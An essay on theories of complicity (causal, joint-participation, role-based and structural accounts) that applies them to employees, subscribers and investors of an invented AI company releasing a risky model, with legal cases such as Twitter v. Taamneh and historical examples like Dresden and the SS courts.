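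The formula depends on how bad the wrong is, not on how much the principal is to blame for it. Suppose Jim shoots a woman because Sam threatens to kill Jim's wife if he doesn't. Jim has done something worse than Sam did, but Sam is more to blame because Jim acted under duress. Likewise, if an AI company's leaders had a good excuse for a wrongful release, such as an honest mistake, a researcher who saw the mistake and helped anyway could still be to blame.

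We invented the company and all the inputs and scales used below to score the researcher and the subscriber. The subscriber's contribution is one divided by the company's 40 million subscribers.

| Input | Researcher who trains models | Subscriber |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility (0 to 1) | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Badness of the release (0 to 100) | 100 | 100 |
| Contribution (0 to 1) | 0.05 | 0.000000025 |
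| Shared purpose (0 to 10) | 0 | 0 |

Each responsibility figure is the product of three scores. The researcher scores 0.8 for acting voluntarily, 1 for knowing that the work contributes, and 0.5 for knowing, or being at fault for not knowing, that the release is wrong. The subscriber scores 1, 0.5 and 0.4 respectively. Contribution here means centrality alone, assuming a 5% chance that the release depended on this researcher and a one in 40 million chance that it depended on this subscriber.

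Researcher: (0.4 × 100 × 0.05) + (0.4 × 0) = 2

Subscriber: (0.2 × 100 × 0.000000025) + (0.2 × 0) = 0.0000005

The researcher's score is four million times the subscriber's. Nearly all of this difference comes from their contributions, because the researcher's responsibility factor is only twice as high. The scores have no unit, so we cannot tell from a score of 2 whether the researcher deserves a lot of blame or a little.

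The scores of zero for shared purpose are debatable. The leaders want to sell a useful product, and nobody at the company wants a catastrophe. If only a wrongful purpose counts, leaders who act recklessly may have no such purpose for others to share. But suppose that wanting the release to succeed is enough, and that the researcher scores 5 for this and the subscriber, who is mildly enthusiastic, scores 1.

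Researcher: 2 + (0.4 × 5) = 4

Subscriber: 0.0000005 + (0.2 × 1) = 0.2000005

Now the researcher scores only about 20 times as much as the subscriber, and almost all of the subscriber's score comes from enthusiasm. This happens because Reagle's formula does not multiply shared purpose by either the contribution or the badness of the wrong. An enthusiast would therefore get the same 0.2 for helping with a trivial wrong as for helping with a terrible one. That is hard to believe, and it would be better to treat shared purpose as making a real contribution worse.

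Lepora and Goodin offer the formula as an aid to decisions. Slim calls their framework "a bit clunky" but believes it will help people think through their situation. The formula seems most useful as a list of questions, though it also shows which answers matter most. Doubling the researcher's centrality would double the first score, but if the researcher had no way of knowing the release was wrong, that score would fall to zero.

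### Complicit, but right to help

Lepora and Goodin's formula measures pro tanto blame, which is the blame an act attracts before we consider what might justify it. A high score therefore would not prove that the researcher should have refused to help.

One of Lepora and Goodin's main examples is the refugee camps that formed around Rwanda during and after the 1994 genocide. Forces that had carried out the genocide took control of camps, diverted aid and used the refugees as human shields. Aid organisations knew that their supplies would strengthen these forces. In the passages georgia15 quotes, Lepora and Goodin conclude that the organisations were complicit, although they had not helped plan the abuse and did not want it. But Lepora and Goodin think it was right to provide medical help at the height of a cholera epidemic, because the good it did outweighed the wrong of contributing to the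 abuse.

The safety researcher at the invented company is in a similar position in one respect. Better safeguards make a catastrophe less likely, but they may also make the leaders more willing to release the model. If this makes the researcher complicit, the reduction in risk may still justify the work. A colleague who only made the model more powerful would not have this justification.

Stanbury, Kerridge and colleagues (2024), in *Do Doctors Have a Responsibility to Challenge the Distorting Influence of Commerce*, apply the framework to a doctor at a fertility clinic. The clinic's board encourages doctors to routinely offer expensive extra treatments, although there is little or no good evidence that they work. The doctor did not make the policy, but most of these treatments require a doctor. Stanbury and colleagues conclude that the doctor is complicit and owes a "moral response". The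 doctor could challenge the policy, take a smaller part in it, or openly justify taking part while raising concerns. Whether the doctor is to blame overall depends on that response.

### Aiding and abetting in law

US courts require more than a knowing contribution. On New Year's night in 2017, a gunman acting for the terrorist group ISIS killed 39 people at the Reina nightclub in Istanbul. The family of one victim, Nawras Alassaf, sued Facebook, Google and Twitter. They argued that the companies knew ISIS was recruiting and raising money on their platforms but failed to stop it. A US statute allows victims of terrorism to sue anyone who "aids and abets, by knowingly providing substantial assistance".

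Justice Thomas's opinion for the Supreme Court (2023) in *Twitter v. Taamneh* drew on an older case, *Halberstam v. Welch*. Bernard Welch was a burglar who killed a man during a break-in. Linda Hamilton, who lived with Welch, had kept the books for Welch's trade in stolen goods for years. A court held Hamilton liable for the killing, although Hamilton was not there and may not have known of it. The case set three requirements:

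- The person who received help committed a wrongful act that caused an injury.
- The helper was generally aware of playing a part in wrongful activity.
- The helper knowingly gave substantial assistance.

The court in *Halberstam* judged whether help was substantial by looking at the nature of the wrong, the amount and duration of the help, whether the helper was present, the helper's relationship to the wrongdoer and the helper's state of mind. These factors overlap a good deal with Lepora and Goodin's dimensions.

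According to Goldman's *The Internet Survives SCOTUS Review (This Time)*, the Supreme Court accepted that Alassaf's family had met the first two requirements, but the claim failed on the third. All nine justices agreed that the law requires "conscious, voluntary, and culpable participation in another's wrongdoing". ISIS had used services open to almost anyone, and the companies had no general duty to rescue its victims. Mayer Brown (2023), a law firm, summarises the Court's worry that a looser test would reach "innocent bystanders" and make ordinary merchants liable for any misuse of their goods.

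The Court ruled similarly in June 2025 in Mexico's lawsuit against American gun companies over weapons that reached drug cartels. According to Weil's *Supreme Court Rejects Mexico's Effort to Hold American Gun Manufacturers Liable* (2025), the justices held that merchants are not liable just because they know some buyers will misuse their goods. To be liable, they must knowingly take steps to promote the crime.

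The reasoning behind these rulings would protect nearly all of an AI company's customers and many of its suppliers. The subscriber pays the same price for the same service as everyone else, has no special relationship with the leaders and does nothing to promote a reckless release. A firm that sells the company electricity on normal terms is in much the same position. The researcher has a closer and longer relationship with the leaders and knows which release the work is for. But the researcher works for a lawful business, unlike Hamilton, who helped with a criminal one. The model also has not injured anybody so far, so there is no injury the researcher could have aided.

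Under English criminal law, someone can be an accomplice to a crime without caring whether it happens. Kaiserman quotes a 1959 judgment that a man who sells a gun for use in a murder may "be indifferent whether the third man lives or dies" and still count as an aider or abettor. That seller knows about a particular planned killing, whereas a gun company knows only that some of its many buyers will commit crimes. An AI company's subscriber is aware only in general terms that the company's leaders worry about catastrophe.

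None of this settles whether the subscriber is morally complicit. Gardner thinks concern for people's freedom is a good reason to keep much of the morality of complicity out of the law, but has little bearing on the morality itself. If courts punished everyone who knowingly helped a wrong in some small way, ordinary trade would become very risky. Someone deciding whether to renew a subscription doesn't create that risk, so they can reasonably apply a stricter test.

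### Help that nobody needed

Critics say that a causal account must excuse anyone whose help was redundant. Suppose someone lends tools to a burglar, who uses them but could easily have broken in without them. The burglary would have happened anyway, so on a causal account the lender seems not to have contributed to it.

Gardner replies that a person can contribute to a wrong without being necessary to it. The burglar got in with the lender's tools, so the loan did help. If the burglar had left the tools in the van, the loan would have been a failed attempt to help, which may be wrong but is not complicity. The lender also cannot defend the loan by pointing to the burglary that would have happened without it, unless the lender made the loan in order to prevent that other burglary. The same reasoning casts doubt on the excuse that someone else would have done the job.

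Lepora and Goodin reach a similar result by considering what might have happened. If four marksmen in a firing squad hit a prisoner's heart at the same moment, no single shot is necessary for his death, but each would have been if the other three guns had jammed. They call such contributions "potentially essential". A backup assassin who never needs to fire is also potentially essential, because the first assassin might have missed.

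Bazargan-Forward describes a harder case, in which a villain asks criminals for donations to hire a hitman. Hundreds of them give small sums, which add up to far more than the hitman costs. Bazargan-Forward argues that no donor caused the murder. That doesn't seem true of the donors whose money the villain spent, because each of their donations was a necessary part of a sum just large enough to pay the hitman. By the same test, each of the seven directors was a cause of the release, even though it needed only four votes. A subscriber whose $20 went towards the launch is also a cause of it, even if the company had plenty of other money.

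But some donations stay at the bottom of the barrel, and the causal theorists disagree about whether those donors are complicit. Gardner holds that such a donor tried to help but failed, unless the gift encouraged the villain. Lepora and Goodin hold that the donor is complicit, because the villain might have needed the money. Bazargan-Forward finds it odd that such a slight chance should make anyone liable for a murder, but still thinks the donor is liable. The donors all gave so that the villain would have someone killed, and it is hard to see why it should matter whose banknotes the villain happened to pick up.

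## Complicity as taking part in a joint project

The legal philosopher Christopher Kutz (2000) holds in *Complicitous Accountability* that anyone who intentionally takes part in a wrong must answer for it in some way. This would explain why all the villain's donors seem liable for the murder, since they all chose to take part. If Kutz is right, a researcher cannot escape responsibility for a wrongful release by showing that it would have gone ahead without them.

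### The Complicity Principle

The central principle of Kutz's theory, which Pauer-Studer, in *Complicity and Conditions of Agency*, quotes in full, has two parts:

- Basis: people are accountable for what others do when they intentionally take part in the others' wrong, or in the harm the others cause.
- Object: they are accountable for the whole of what the group does, "independently of the actual difference I make".

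Kutz contrasts this view with two principles that many people take for granted. Under the Individual Difference Principle, I am accountable for a harm only if what I did affected whether it happened. Under the Control Principle, I am accountable only for events I can control. The first would help excuse the researcher who trains models because the team would probably have managed without them, and the second would do so because the researcher could not cancel the release.

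In Kutz's main example, about 8,000 airmen took part in the Allied bombing of Dresden in 1945, which caused a firestorm. As Kutz describes it, the raids were inhumane and had no strategic value, and this should have been obvious at the time. Each airman's contribution was tiny, and the city would have burned even if any one of them had stayed behind, so each could apparently tell a survivor truthfully that he had made no difference.

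Levine, in *Christopher Kutz on Complicity*, imagines someone who admits belonging to a group that killed 35,000 civilians for no military purpose, but doesn't care because their own part didn't change the number. We would think something was morally wrong with this person. Levine thinks the airmen owe regret, remembrance, self-scrutiny and perhaps support for peace with post-war Germany, while someone who spent the war at home in Iowa does not. It is easier to accept that taking part calls for these responses than that it makes each airman as guilty as someone who burned the city alone.

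Dresden is a weaker counterexample to the causal account than it looks. If we divide Levine's figure of 35,000 deaths equally among 8,000 airmen, each is responsible for more than four. Killing four people is terrible, even if they are a tiny share of the firestorm's victims. Each airman also helped to determine which streets burned and when. The real disagreement is about an airman whose bombs all landed in empty fields. On Kutz's principle he is accountable for the firestorm, whereas Gardner would presumably say he tried to contribute and failed.

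### Participatory and shared intentions

Kutz argues that people are connected to a group's wrong by a participatory intention, the intention to do their own part in something the group does together. In his example of a picnic, I buy the wine and you buy the cheese. Each of us is the "exclusive" author of one purchase, but we are both "inclusive" authors of the picnic because we each bought something for it. My purchase is connected to the picnic by its purpose, so I took part even if I dropped the wine on the way.

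According to Smith (2014), in *Does Kutz's Theory of Joint Action Attribute Responsibility to Shareowners?*, people can have a participatory intention without supporting the group's goal or telling anyone what they intend. An employee who cares only about their salary can still take part in what the company does. But the participants' goals must actually overlap. Two friends who want to have dinner together do not yet have a joint goal if one insists on a French restaurant and the other on a Vietnamese one.

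The philosopher Michael Bratman sets a higher standard for what he calls shared intention. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Shared Agency* gives the example of two people who each intend to paint a house together, but one plans to paint it all green and the other all purple. Bratman would say they do not share an intention, because each must also intend that their plans fit together. *Shared Agency in Modest Sociality* adds that each must intend the activity to come about partly through the other's intention, and that the two must respond to each other as they go.

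A close-knit group of researchers might meet these conditions, but a company of 3,000 people would not, because a researcher may have no idea what the sales team is planning. Lawson (2013) explains in *Individual complicity in collective wrongdoing* that Kutz asks for less because he does not want people to escape blame by saying that they were only doing their job. He also does not want to excuse members of a crime syndicate just because their bosses hid from them what the others were doing. Salomone-Sehr goes further in *How to be minimalist about shared agency*, arguing that people can act together without sharing any intention. Bratman was trying to explain what it is to act together, not who deserves blame, so Kutz can use a looser standard without showing that Bratman was wrong.

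### Whom the principle reaches

The joint-project account applies most easily to a researcher who joins an AI company to help build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person. This researcher knows what the company is trying to do and intends to help it succeed. The account applies almost as well to the researcher at the invented company, even if they took the job for the money.

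This researcher may never have intended a catastrophe, but the wrong in question is the release, and they knew how risky it was while they did their part. Kutz considers an engineer who designs control modules for a large company and has reason to believe that it uses them in land mines as well as in consumer goods. According to Pauer-Studer, Kutz counts the engineer as complicit, even if they have doubts about the mines, because they constantly work with the company.

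It is harder to say whether contractors take part in a joint project. Another of Kutz's characters, Miriam, is a pacifist who works in a university laboratory. The Defense Department pays for her research and is likely to use it in weapons. Miriam says that she only works in the lab, but Kutz replies that her work makes sense only as part of the larger project. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a graduate student in a similar position, whose funding exists because the United States wants to win the space race. The entry suggests that the student, who cares about a career and a mortgage, need not be committed to winning the race.

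It is hard to see why Miriam takes part in the larger project if the student does not. Pauer-Studer points out that some people deceive themselves so well that they can sincerely describe their work as harmless, and looks to the norms of their role instead. A simpler test is whether the task would have any point without the rest of the project. Unlike an electrician who mends the office lights, a contractor who writes practice problems for the company's new model resembles Miriam, because the problems are useful only as a step towards the model. Someone who labels photographs through an agency, without knowing which company wants them, cannot intend to do their part in that company's release.

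Now suppose that the subscriber only wants help with homework. The subscription would serve that purpose even if the company never released another model. The philosopher John Searle, whose example the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells, imagines people in a park who all run to the same shelter when it starts to rain. They are not acting together, as dancers making the same movements in a performance would be. The company's 40 million subscribers are like the people caught in the rain. Each of them takes part with the company in a small transaction, the sale of a month's access, but not in the release.

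A subscriber who believes that AI progress benefits the world is probably still not taking part in a joint project with the company. Searle imagines business graduates who each pursue their own profit because they believe this will help humanity, and he denies that they are acting together. It would be different if someone subscribed mainly to help the company beat its rivals, much as a supporter donates to a political campaign.

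The index-fund saver does not know that the fund holds the company, so they can hardly intend to do their part in its releases. It is disputed whether even shareholders who know what they own are complicit. In *Complicity, Conspiracy, and Shareholder Liability*, Kutz (2000) discusses shareholders' liability for harm done by their companies as an example of being accountable for what one takes part in. Smith explains that Kutz does not hold shareholders morally responsible for the harmful acts. But Kutz thinks they should pay, without limit, for damage that their company cannot pay for. Shareholders can normally lose only what they have invested, but under this rule the saver could owe far more than the $500 they had in the company after a catastrophe.

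Smith objects that shareholders take part in the stock market rather than in each company whose shares they hold. On this view, they would answer only for what they gained from wrongdoing. This seems right for savers, but not for early investors, who gave the founders money to build this particular company.

### How much each participant answers for

The Complicity Principle makes every participant accountable for the whole wrong. Margaret Gilbert, another theorist of joint action, objects that on a strong reading we could blame any one airman for the destruction of Dresden. Similarly, at an AI company, we would blame a junior engineer for the release as much as the chief executive.

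Kutz allows for degrees of complicity. He compares a vice-president for sales, an engineer and a shipping clerk at a company that sells land mines. The vice-president cannot sell mines without thinking about what they do, while the clerk only has to send out packages in good order. Kutz places the vice-president near the core of the company's activity and the clerk at its edge.

Lawson's general rule is that people are more to blame the more their work forces them to treat the group's goal as their own. The clerk might work 12-hour shifts while the vice-president makes only occasional decisions, but we would still blame the vice-president more. How much someone contributes matters too, but only after we know what kind of role they have.

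By this rule, the chief executive is the most to blame for the release, because their job is to make it succeed. The researcher who trains models comes next, since their job is to make the model as capable as possible. The safety researcher comes last, because their job is to find out whether the model is dangerous, which they could do well even if the company never released it. This ranking is plausible, but Lawson accepts that nobody can put clear numbers on the differences.

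### Lawson's wider principle

Kutz does not think that people who pollute are complicit in this way, because they do not intend to pollute together. Lawson thinks this excuses too many people. Under Lawson's modified principle, people are accountable when they knowingly contribute to a harm that results from everyone's contributions, even if they have no common goal. In Lawson's example, motorists are accountable for climate change if they ought to recognise that they are adding to it.

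This principle would make the subscriber complicit again, provided they ought to realise that subscriptions help to keep a dangerous model on sale. Lawson answers the worry that such a principle demands too much by arguing that someone with a remote role and a tiny effect deserves very little blame, and that ordinary reasons can justify what they do. A shipping clerk with a family to support and few other job offers is almost certainly justified. A student who subscribes to finish homework has a weaker reason, but subscribing also needs less justification.

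But if people have no common goal, it is unclear who belongs to the group. The fishing crews off Newfoundland were not pursuing a joint project when the cod stock collapsed, and it would have collapsed even if any one trawler had stayed in port. We can identify who might share the blame only by asking who was catching the cod. Lawson's principle therefore depends on causal contributions, although none of them has to be decisive.

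### Authorising someone else

If I intend to do my part in a wrong, I should clearly answer for that part, but it is less clear why I should also answer for yours. Kutz's explanation is that when our intentions overlap, each person's will shows itself in what the others do. Critics find this too metaphorical, since thirty people may all believe that it is raining in Seattle without any of them believing it on behalf of the others. The explanation may also hold people responsible for too much. It would make a baker who made bread for the airmen, in order to help them destroy Dresden, responsible for everything the airmen did.

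Bazargan-Forward offers a more concrete explanation, that accomplices can authorise the wrongdoer to act for them. Suppose a disabled person asks a friend to clean their front yard, and the friend agrees. Later, while out on an errand, the friend passes the yard without recognising the house, cleans it only because the mess is annoying, and carelessly damages the neighbours' orchids. The request did not cause the damage, but Bazargan-Forward thinks the disabled person is liable to the neighbours.

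Bazargan-Forward calls an accomplice's liability "derivative" because it comes from the liability of the person who commits the wrong. But it also depends on something the accomplice intentionally did. In vicarious liability, by contrast, someone who did nothing wrong is liable for what another person did because of a formal relationship, such as being their parent.

The villain's donors are derivatively liable for the murder. By asking for money to hire a hitman, the villain implicitly promised to hire one, so the donors could complain if the villain spent the money on something else. Bazargan-Forward thinks this kind of authority over another person's actions comes in degrees. It is stronger if both sides see one as acting for the other, if more is at stake, or if the agreement is more formal.

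This works well for people who fund an AI company. If the founders had spent the early investor's $10 million on a yacht, the investor could have complained that the money was for building AI. The subscriber could complain if the service stopped working, but not if the company cancelled its next release.

The researcher is a harder case because at work the leaders usually authorise the researcher to act for the company, rather than the reverse. Defenders of this approach can reply that people who freely and knowingly make a substantial contribution to a common plan tacitly authorise the others to carry out the rest. That seems true of a gang of bank robbers, but less true of a researcher who told the leaders in writing that they should not release the model. The researcher's objection would have to be sincere, though, since a man who leaves a hitman a pile of money cannot escape responsibility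 by saying that he isn't asking for anything.

### Intentions that change nothing

Suppose a gang robs a bank and kills two witnesses. Its lookout falls asleep, but the robbery goes as planned. Many people would say the lookout is partly liable for the deaths, which suggests that intending to take part is enough to make someone share liability.

Critics reply that we are probably assuming that the lookout did make a difference, for instance by giving the others confidence. They change the example so that everyone, including the lookout, knows in advance that the lookout will sleep through the robbery, and nobody's plans depend on the lookout. The lookout now seems more like a bystander, though one who should have called the police. Similarly, a member of a firing squad who unknowingly fires a blank at an innocent prisoner is to blame for trying to kill someone, but a member who knew it was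 a blank would not have been trying to kill anyone.

These examples make it hard to believe that an intention is enough by itself. But the critics are asking whether it would be permissible to kill the lookout or the shooter to save the victims, and killing someone requires a much stronger justification than expecting regret and self-scrutiny from them, as Levine does of the airmen. An intention might justify that expectation even if it doesn't justify killing.

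Kutz's later work also lets him accept much of the objection. In *Causeless complicity* (2007), a reply to Gardner, he argues that an accomplice's help must be of a kind that could have contributed to the wrong, even if it made no difference in the end. He discusses Larkin, a New Zealander who overheard men at a party planning to rob a liquor store and went to keep watch without telling them. The court found Larkin had arrived too late to be an accomplice. Kutz thinks he would have been one if the burglary had still been going on, because he was ready to warn the burglars and they might have needed a warning. A lookout whom everyone expects to be asleep offers no such help. This brings Kutz close to Lepora and Goodin, who also count help that the wrongdoer might have needed.

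Kutz was mainly interested in US government lawyers who argued, after the attacks of September 11, 2001, that many detainees fell outside the laws against torture. Officials would probably have authorised much of the abuse without this advice, but Kutz thinks the lawyers were still complicit because their advice could have made a difference. They could have said "wait a minute", but they answered "good idea, boss". A safety researcher who writes a reassuring report for leaders who have already made up their minds would be in a similar position. The researcher at the invented company helped warn its leaders of the risk, which is much closer to saying "wait a minute".

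If the company had dropped one researcher's part of the training method just before the launch, without telling them, Gardner would presumably treat this as another failed attempt to help. On Kutz's view, the researcher would still be complicit, because they did their part and the company could easily have used it. Kutz's answer seems better, since this researcher differs from the rest of the team only by luck.

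### What the six people would answer for

For now, the six people can be held responsible only for the release, not for a catastrophe. If the release was wrong, Kutz's principle seems to imply the following about their responsibility.

| Person | Verdict if taking part is what counts | Difference from the causal account |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executive | The most to blame, for directing the whole project | None: a principal on both |
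| Researcher who trains models | Answers for the release, though less than the chief executive | Answers for what the team did together, and not only for helping |
| Safety researcher | Also took part, but reducing the risk may justify it | Complicit even if the safeguards did not make the leaders more willing to release |
| Subscriber | Not complicit, unless we accept Lawson's wider principle | May be very slightly complicit on the causal account |
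| Early investor | Complicit if releasing such models was part of the plan they funded | It does not matter whether the company could have found the money elsewhere |
| Index-fund saver | Not complicit, though Kutz might make them help pay for repairs | Not complicit on either, knowing nothing about it |

The two accounts disagree most about people who contribute a great deal without joining in. A firm that sells the company much of its electricity may contribute more to the release than any single researcher. On the causal account, this contribution counts against the firm if it knows, or ought to know, that the release is wrong. Kutz treats helping a wrong without meaning to promote it as facilitation, which he discusses separately from taking part.

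## Duties that come from a role or from a place in the system

Suppose a director and an electrician who is mending the lights both hear at a board meeting that a new model is dangerous, and both say nothing. The director seems to have done something worse, even if nobody would have listened to either of them. A simple explanation is that speaking up was the director's job. Theories about helping or joining in do not easily explain the difference, since both people only kept quiet.

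Some philosophers therefore start from a person's position instead of their contribution. A position can be a role with duties attached, or a place in a larger system, such as a market, which many people keep going although nobody designed it.

### What four roles require

In *Responsibility and Global Labor Justice*, the political theorist Iris Marion Young (2004) starts from an account of role responsibility by Goodin, Lepora's co-author. On his account, people have some freedom over how they carry out the duties of their role, but they may have to make up for other people's failures, even without extra reward.

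Directors must make sure that somebody oversees the company properly. They owe the company care and loyalty, which in practice usually means looking after its shareholders. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must also weigh the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, but those people cannot sue if the directors ignore them. Directors also have a duty to inform themselves, so a director who never asks to see the safety tests can't plead ignorance of the results.

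Evaluators have a duty to give decision-makers an accurate account of the danger, even when it is unwelcome. If the company publishes their findings, evaluators owe the public the same accuracy. The safety researcher at the invented company would violate this duty by reporting the 2% estimate as "very low" because the leaders were in a hurry.

Professional codes set out what engineers owe the public. In the United States, the National Society of Professional Engineers requires its members to put public safety first. If someone overrules an engineer's judgment in a way that endangers life, the engineer must tell the employer or client and any other appropriate authority. The 2018 code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery, a society for computing professionals, similarly requires members to report signs of risks that might cause harm, and says they may need to blow the whistle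 if their leaders do not act. It also warns that careless reporting can itself do harm. When nobody can reliably predict a system's future risks, the code says developers should keep reassessing the risk while people use the system, or not deploy it.

Read literally, that last rule covers many of the models AI companies release. But the societies have little power to enforce their codes. They can expel a member, though most AI researchers don't need a licence and could keep working. The codes are therefore better evidence of the profession's expectations than of its members' behaviour.

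The trustees of a pension fund owe loyalty and care to its savers. They must manage the money for the savers' benefit and not to promote causes of their own, so a trustee should not sell the company's shares merely because they disapprove of AI. But the index-fund saver has only 1% of their pension in the company, and a catastrophe could destroy the other 99% as well. A trustee therefore has reason to ask how the fund's manager votes on safety, and can do so without going beyond the role.

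### When an institution defeats the point of a role

Someone can do their job conscientiously and still be complicit because of the institution they work for. Pauer-Studer argues this from the case of Konrad Morgen, a judge in the courts that the SS, the Nazi paramilitary organisation, set up for its own members in 1939. Morgen prosecuted SS officers for corruption and for killing camp prisoners without orders. He arrested the head of the Gestapo at Auschwitz for 2,000 murders, and persuaded a court to issue a warrant for Adolf Eichmann for misappropriating diamonds. He took risks, and an earlier investigation had cost him his rank. But he could not prosecute the people who had ordered the mass murder of Jews, and he never came close to stopping it.

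The SS judge Morgen is a difficult case for Kutz, who bases complicity on the intention to take part, because Morgen wanted to rid the SS of crime and his attitude to its values kept changing. Pauer-Studer looks at his profession instead. Some rules define a practice. A basketball player who commits a foul is still playing basketball, but one who rejects the rules altogether is not. A practice also has a standard of success, which for judges is justice. If an institution makes it impossible to meet that standard, people who work there cannot coherently claim to be practising the profession.

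Morgen told an American interrogator after the war that he had "investigated war crimes like you are doing now". Pauer-Studer thinks this comparison fails because the SS courts belonged to a system in which Hitler's orders counted as law. No judge could do justice there, and Morgen knew enough to realise it. His work on the camps also helped Himmler, the head of the SS, who allowed a trial to deter camp commandants from corruption.

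Pauer-Studer argues that people who work for a bad organisation cannot defend themselves by saying they were practising an honourable profession that merely happened to be located there. She does not conclude that everyone who works there is complicit in all the organisation does, since some may stay to undermine it.

AI safety researchers often rely on a defence of this kind. Testing a model for danger is meant to change what the company does if the result is bad enough. If the leaders would release the model whatever the tests showed, a safety researcher could not honestly describe the job as keeping the public safe. The invented company's decision to go ahead at 2% does not show that its leaders would ignore any result, because they might have stopped at 20%. But a researcher whose team has never delayed a launch, and whose leaders won't name a result that would delay one, has good reason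 to doubt that the job is meant to keep the public safe.

Leaders may defend themselves by appealing to the public good. Pauer-Studer imagines a mayor who cooperates with criminal gangs and says it is for the good of the town. The defence fails because cooperating probably strengthens the gangs, when a decent mayor should be weakening them. A chief executive who speeds up a dangerous technology in the name of safety is open to the same objection. The strength of the objection depends on the facts, because a mayor whose deal with the gangs did reduce murders would have a much better defence.

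Pauer-Studer's argument is less convincing about other jobs. It implies that Miriam, the pacifist in Kutz's example, cannot call herself a researcher because decent science has a different aim from making weapons. Yet her experiments might be excellent science. The argument also does not apply to people who never claimed to be doing anything noble. If a researcher who trains models says "I make them as capable as I can, and it pays well", that is a coherent description of the job, and any objection to it must rest on a different argument.

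### When silence makes someone an accomplice

In *Silence as Complicity and Action as Silence*, Donohue gives the example of Benedict, who sits on the board of a large company that he knows is doing serious wrong. Benedict says nothing to the other directors, regulators or the press. Donohue thinks he is complicit even though he isn't trying to help the company do wrong and speaking up might not have changed anything.

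Donohue argues that we have duties about how other people make decisions. Most of us accept that we should not lie to or manipulate them, and sometimes we should also tell them they are about to do wrong. A person who fails in such a duty is complicit in the wrong that follows. Benedict's position on the board gives him a duty to object, while the electrician, who has no such position, may have none.

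A causal theorist such as Gardner could reply that omissions can be causes, so Benedict's silence may have contributed to the wrong. But as Donohue points out, we would still need to know which omissions count. Millions of people failed to object to the invented company's release, and calling them all accomplices would be absurd. We can narrow the group by asking who had a duty to object.

People without a special role may have such a duty too. Donohue draws on the philosopher Jennifer Lackey, who argues that we have a duty to object when someone says something false or harmful. Like the duty to give to charity, it does not apply on every occasion. It depends on what others in the conversation do and on the objector's social position. Donohue thinks it matters how risky objecting is for each person, not only how likely they are to succeed. So we can expect more of a famous researcher whom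 every rival would hire than of someone still on probation.

The reason to speak up is less obvious when people know that nobody will listen. Donohue answers that we seldom know this for certain, and that we should treat other people as able to change their minds. Some duties also hold when fulfilling them does no visible good, such as the duty to keep a promise that benefits nobody. Donohue admits that not everyone will agree. The case is easier to make for directors, because meeting minutes can record an objection that staff, regulators or a later board may read. The objection can still be useful even if it fails to persuade the other directors.

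Silence can also mislead. Sanford Goldberg, another philosopher whom Donohue cites, holds that we are entitled to assume that people who stay silent in a conversation have no objection to what we say. Suppose the leaders present the 2% estimate to the 150 people on the training team and ask for comments. If each of them waits for someone else to object, the leaders may reasonably believe that the whole team agrees. The safety researcher, who helped to write the warning, is in a better position. Donohue allows that earlier conversations can discharge the duty, so the researcher need not repeat the warning every week, although new evidence would call for a new one.

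Donohue wants to explain all complicity in this way, including complicity through action. Suppose Betsy drives Adam to a bank so that he can rob it. Donohue says that by driving him, she acts as though robbing banks were permissible, and so fails to take due care over what other people believe. This seems to miss the main problem, which is that she is helping him commit the robbery. Donohue is still inclined to call Betsy complicit even if she spends the whole journey explaining why robbery is wrong, but accepts that intuitions differ.

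We can keep Donohue's account of silence, but it doesn't explain every duty. A researcher who objects to the release at every meeting has met the duty to speak, but whether they should keep training the model depends on what their work contributes.

### Conflicting duties, and duties the company writes

An engineer has a duty of loyalty to an employer and a duty to protect the public, and these can conflict. In serious cases, the duty to the public should take priority, because an employer and an employee cannot use a contract to cancel what one of them owes to everyone else. Loyalty is still a reason to raise the problem inside the company first and to keep secrets unrelated to the danger. The professional codes for engineering and computing broadly take this approach, but an engineer cannot use them to work out how to weigh a 2% risk of catastrophe against a model's benefits.

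A deeper problem is that companies decide what most roles involve. An AI company could tell its safety researchers to write reports but never to contact the board, and tell its directors to read only a one-page summary. Everyone might then do their job well while the company released a dangerous model. Professional codes help because they come from outside the company, but they mostly guide people who notice a danger and do little when the way jobs are set up leaves nobody able to notice it.

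Young describes this problem in the clothing industry. A retailer's spokeswoman expresses concern about conditions in distant factories and shifts responsibility onto subcontractors. A lawyer makes sure the contracts are legal, and a sales clerk flatters the customers. All three are good at their jobs, but it is nobody's job to protect factory workers who try to form a union. Young concludes that asking people to carry out their roles is not enough when the roles are part of what is wrong.

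### The sweatshop case

*Responsibility and Global Justice* (Young, 2005) reports that most of the workers in the factories are women or girls, some only 13 or 14. In busy seasons they typically work 10 to 16 hours a day, often for less than the legal minimum wage. Bosses commonly threaten or fire workers who try to organise, and have beaten or killed some of them. In the 1990s, campaigners in rich countries began asking shoppers, shops and universities to take responsibility for these conditions. Many replied that the factories had nothing to do with them.

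This reply is tempting because the supply chain between a shop and a factory is long. The American retailer J.C. Penney bought clothes from a US importer, which ordered them from an exporter in the Philippines. The exporter hired a local contractor, who divided the work among smaller factories, and some of these passed it on to people sewing at home. J.C. Penney had more than 2,000 suppliers in over 80 countries. The workers' wages were generally a small part of the shop price, often less than 6%.

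Young thinks factory owners who break labour laws are to blame, and so are governments that let them. But their excuses contain some truth. The owners say they are close to bankruptcy and would lose orders if they paid more. Governments of poor countries say they need the jobs, and that investors will go elsewhere if they enforce strict rules. Young calls the result structural injustice. Large groups of people live under a constant threat of domination or deprivation while others benefit. This happens because many people and organisations pursue their own goals within rules that almost everyone accepts.

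Ordinary blame, which Young calls the liability model, applies to the people who caused a harm voluntarily and knowingly, and usually clears everyone else. It treats the harm as a departure from a normal state of affairs. Young keeps this model for people such as the factory owners, but adds a social connection model for cases where the normal state of affairs is itself unjust. Under this model, everyone whose actions contribute to the system shares a duty to change it, whether or not they are to blame. Punishing one owner does not release the shoppers from this duty. Neither does shutting a factory, since two more are likely to open elsewhere.

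No one can change the system alone, so people can carry out the duty only by acting together. Young doubts that anyone can escape the duty by withdrawing from the system. A shopper who avoids a brand has no effect on the factories and still depends on the same system for other goods, though an organised boycott may work.

Young's model fits the pressures around the invented company's release better than it fits the release itself. Two rivals are close behind, investors want growth, and customers reward whichever company has the most capable model. Each of these people may be behaving normally, but together they make it harder for the company to be cautious. A few identifiable people approved the release after seeing the evidence, so if it was wrong, the liability model applies to them.

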